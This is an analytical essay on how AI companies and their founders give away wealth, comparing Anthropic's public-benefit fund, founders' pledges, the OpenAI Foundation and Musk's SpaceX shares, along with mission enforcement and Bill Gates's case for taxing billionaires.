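The United States has about 73 million children. To give each of them one share, at an illustrative price of $100, Musk would need to give away $7.3 billion of stock. Even if each share grew a hundredfold, to $10,000, it would pay for part of a university degree but wouldn't replace a wage.

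Nobody can demand a share before it arrives, because American courts don't generally enforce a simple promise to make a gift. But once a child owns a share, Musk can't take it back if her parents criticise him. Giving children shares this way would be a very small version of universal basic capital.

Like other one-off distributions, it would also leave out children born later and might tempt poor families to sell. A share gives its owner a say only if it carries a vote, and most of these shareholders would be too young to vote.

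### Five questions

The table puts the same five questions to each arrangement.

| | Anthropic's fund | Founders' 80% pledge | OpenAI Foundation | Musk's SpaceX shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipients? | Anthropic, as the fund's owner | Each founder | The Foundation's board | Musk, who has chosen all American children |
| Can anyone claim the benefit by right? | No | No | No, but attorneys general can enforce the charity's purpose | Not before delivery; afterwards the child owns the share |
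| Who can end it? | Anthropic, unless it has signed a binding commitment | Each founder | The board can stop making a grant, but nobody can return the assets to private owners | Musk, until he hands over the shares |
| What must be disclosed? | Whatever securities law requires of a listed company, which need not include a list of grants | Very little, though directors must report gifts of the company's shares | A yearly return that includes the Foundation's grants | Nothing about the promise itself beyond ordinary company reporting |
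| Do recipients gain any say over the company? | No | No | No, though the Foundation has a great deal | At most one vote each |

The OpenAI Foundation does best on permanence and disclosure, mainly because it is a charity. Musk's shares are the only benefit that recipients could keep against the giver's wishes, but they are tiny. Anthropic's founders have promised a much larger part of their wealth than Musk has, but each of them is free to stop.

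Anthropic says its fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes. That is about $280 billion at $83 a share. Only a quarter of this is in the fund, and the rest depends on promises such as those the founders made. Fewer than half of the Giving Pledge signatories who have died kept their pledges.

Even the fund alone could do an enormous amount for welfare. At $382 each, $70 billion would pay for about 184 million business grants like the ones in Uganda. It would pay for 70 million of the cisterns that made Brazilian families less reliant on their mayors. (Selling so many shares at once would lower their price, so these numbers are too high, but the order of magnitude is probably right.)

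Spending of that kind could reduce dependence without giving Anthropic any control over the recipients. If the fund instead spent 5% of its value each year supporting workers who had lost their jobs, at $30,000 each, it could support about 117,000 of them. All of them would need Anthropic to keep paying. Anthropic would have much more power over those workers than over a family with a cistern, even though its motives and legal structure would be the same.

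### How much flexibility does a donor need?

Anthropic's strongest argument for staying flexible about its giving is that AI is progressing quickly. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, and thinks the pace of progress may call for something bolder. Nobody knows which jobs will disappear first, so a list of beneficiaries fixed in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. A private fund could also help people whom a legislature would ignore, such as foreign workers.

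This is a good reason for flexibility about whom to help next, but a weaker one for being able to stop helping someone who has already rearranged her life around the payments. Anthropic could sign a contract with each recipient that guaranteed payment for, say, five years. It could still react quickly to new problems, and a recipient could sue if the money stopped early.

Flexibility over the shares themselves is harder to justify. Anthropic could transfer them irrevocably to an independent body, though that body might spend the money badly or keep the shares too long because it expected them to rise.

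Critics also question why the companies are giving. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that the announcement came before a record-breaking share sale and amid "increasingly negative public reactions" to AI. The motive could matter even to grant recipients who don't care whether a donor wanted good publicity, because a donor that gives to improve its reputation has less reason to continue once that reputation is secure or beyond repair.

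Gifts can also make potential critics reluctant to speak. In June, Anthropic announced the Claude Corps, a programme that pays fellows to work with non-profits. It offers at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude. A small charity might benefit a lot from this, but it might also hesitate to publish a report on harm Claude had done to its clients, even if nobody at Anthropic had asked it to keep quiet.

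### Enforcing a mission

If recipients have no rights of their own, they have to rely on somebody else to hold the companies to their stated purposes. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a law professor's report for the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the industry, examines whether corporate structure affects how companies keep to those purposes. Google is an ordinary for-profit company, OpenAI has gone from non-profit to public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its trust. The report finds that all three nevertheless end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

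Her explanation is that frontier AI is extremely expensive, and a company that constantly needs new money has to please the people who supply it. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its November share sale raised about $117 billion after fees, by Zinner's account, and made the need for money less urgent. But Anthropic also has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, spread over a much longer period.

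The phrase "any tensions" seems too strong. When Anthropic put 5% of its shares in the fund, its investors lost something, unless the company takes the shares back or the goodwill is worth $70 billion to them. Still, three companies are too few to show what a better structure could achieve, and Lévesque is surely right that a mission statement doesn't enforce itself.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and the people such a company is supposed to help can't sue it for neglecting them. Only shareholders can bring such a case, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. A worker whom Claude has replaced could lobby or protest, but to ask a court whether the company had given her interests any weight, she would need to own that much stock, alone or with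 other shareholders.

OpenAI's board showed in 2023 that having a legal power and being able to use it can be very different. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. (An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety.)

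The employees succeeded because OpenAI could not have functioned without them. If AI did most of the research, the company would depend on them less. That might make it easier for a future board to dismiss a chief executive, or for the chief executive to ignore everyone else.

Ben & Jerry's is another precedent. When Unilever bought the ice cream brand in 2000, the brand kept an independent board to protect its social mission. A dispute over the brand's politics in 2021 led to boycotts, and seven American states pulled almost $1 billion of pension money out of Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive and then spun off its entire ice cream business, so the board could no longer cost Unilever money.

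The guardians at Ben & Jerry's were in a subsidiary, so the parent could remove them by getting rid of the subsidiary. OpenAI did the reverse and put its charity above the business, which can't dismiss it. Anthropic's trust is also above the company, in that it elects most of the directors. Anthropic's public benefit fund is in the weaker position, below a parent that owns it completely.

### Bill Gates on who should pay

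Bill Gates, one of the world's largest donors, told the *Financial Times* that the main responsibility for dealing with inequality "will always rest with governments". *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* (Pringle, 2026) reports his argument that philanthropy can't be the safety net because it is voluntary. He would tax billionaires first and let them give away "whatever's left over". In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates also urges American lawmakers to make AI their top priority.

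Gates is giving virtually all his wealth, about $100 billion, to his foundation, which has to spend it within 20 years. That averages $5 billion a year, or roughly 60 cents for each person on Earth. This money can save many lives if it goes to well-chosen projects, but it couldn't provide even a small income for everyone.

Taxing a fortune before its owner gives it away affects who controls the money as well as how much the public receives. Suppose a donor has a fortune of 100 and always gives away 80% of what he has. Without a tax, he decides how to spend 80 and keeps 20. If the government first takes half, voters and their representatives direct 50, while he directs 40 and keeps 10. The public gets 90 instead of 80, and the amount he controls, including what he keeps, falls from 100 to 50.

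Gates would also tax robots and AI tokens, the units of text that AI models process. He objects that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off the cost of a robot at once. Wages are deductible too, so the payroll tax is probably the more important difference. An American employer's share of that tax on a $50,000 salary is $3,825 a year. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says he favours taxes in general but disagrees with Gates about taxing robots.

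Other billionaires have been less welcoming of taxes. Pringle reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former chief executive Eric Schmidt have headed for states with lower taxes while California considers a tax on billionaires. A federal tax would be harder to escape because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but Congress would have to pass it despite opposition from people who can afford extensive lobbying.

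Gates's proposal could reduce help for people in poor countries. His foundation has spent much of its money on health there, where a dollar goes further, whereas governments spend almost all their revenue at home. If the donor with a fortune of 100 would have given his 80 to people abroad, a 50% tax would cut that to 40, and the government would spend most of the 50 it collected on Americans. The tax would spread power more widely within the United States but halve the donor's help to some of the poorest people in the world. Gates hopes that young donors will complement "whatever government aid there is", but people in the countries receiving this help can't vote on the donations or the aid.
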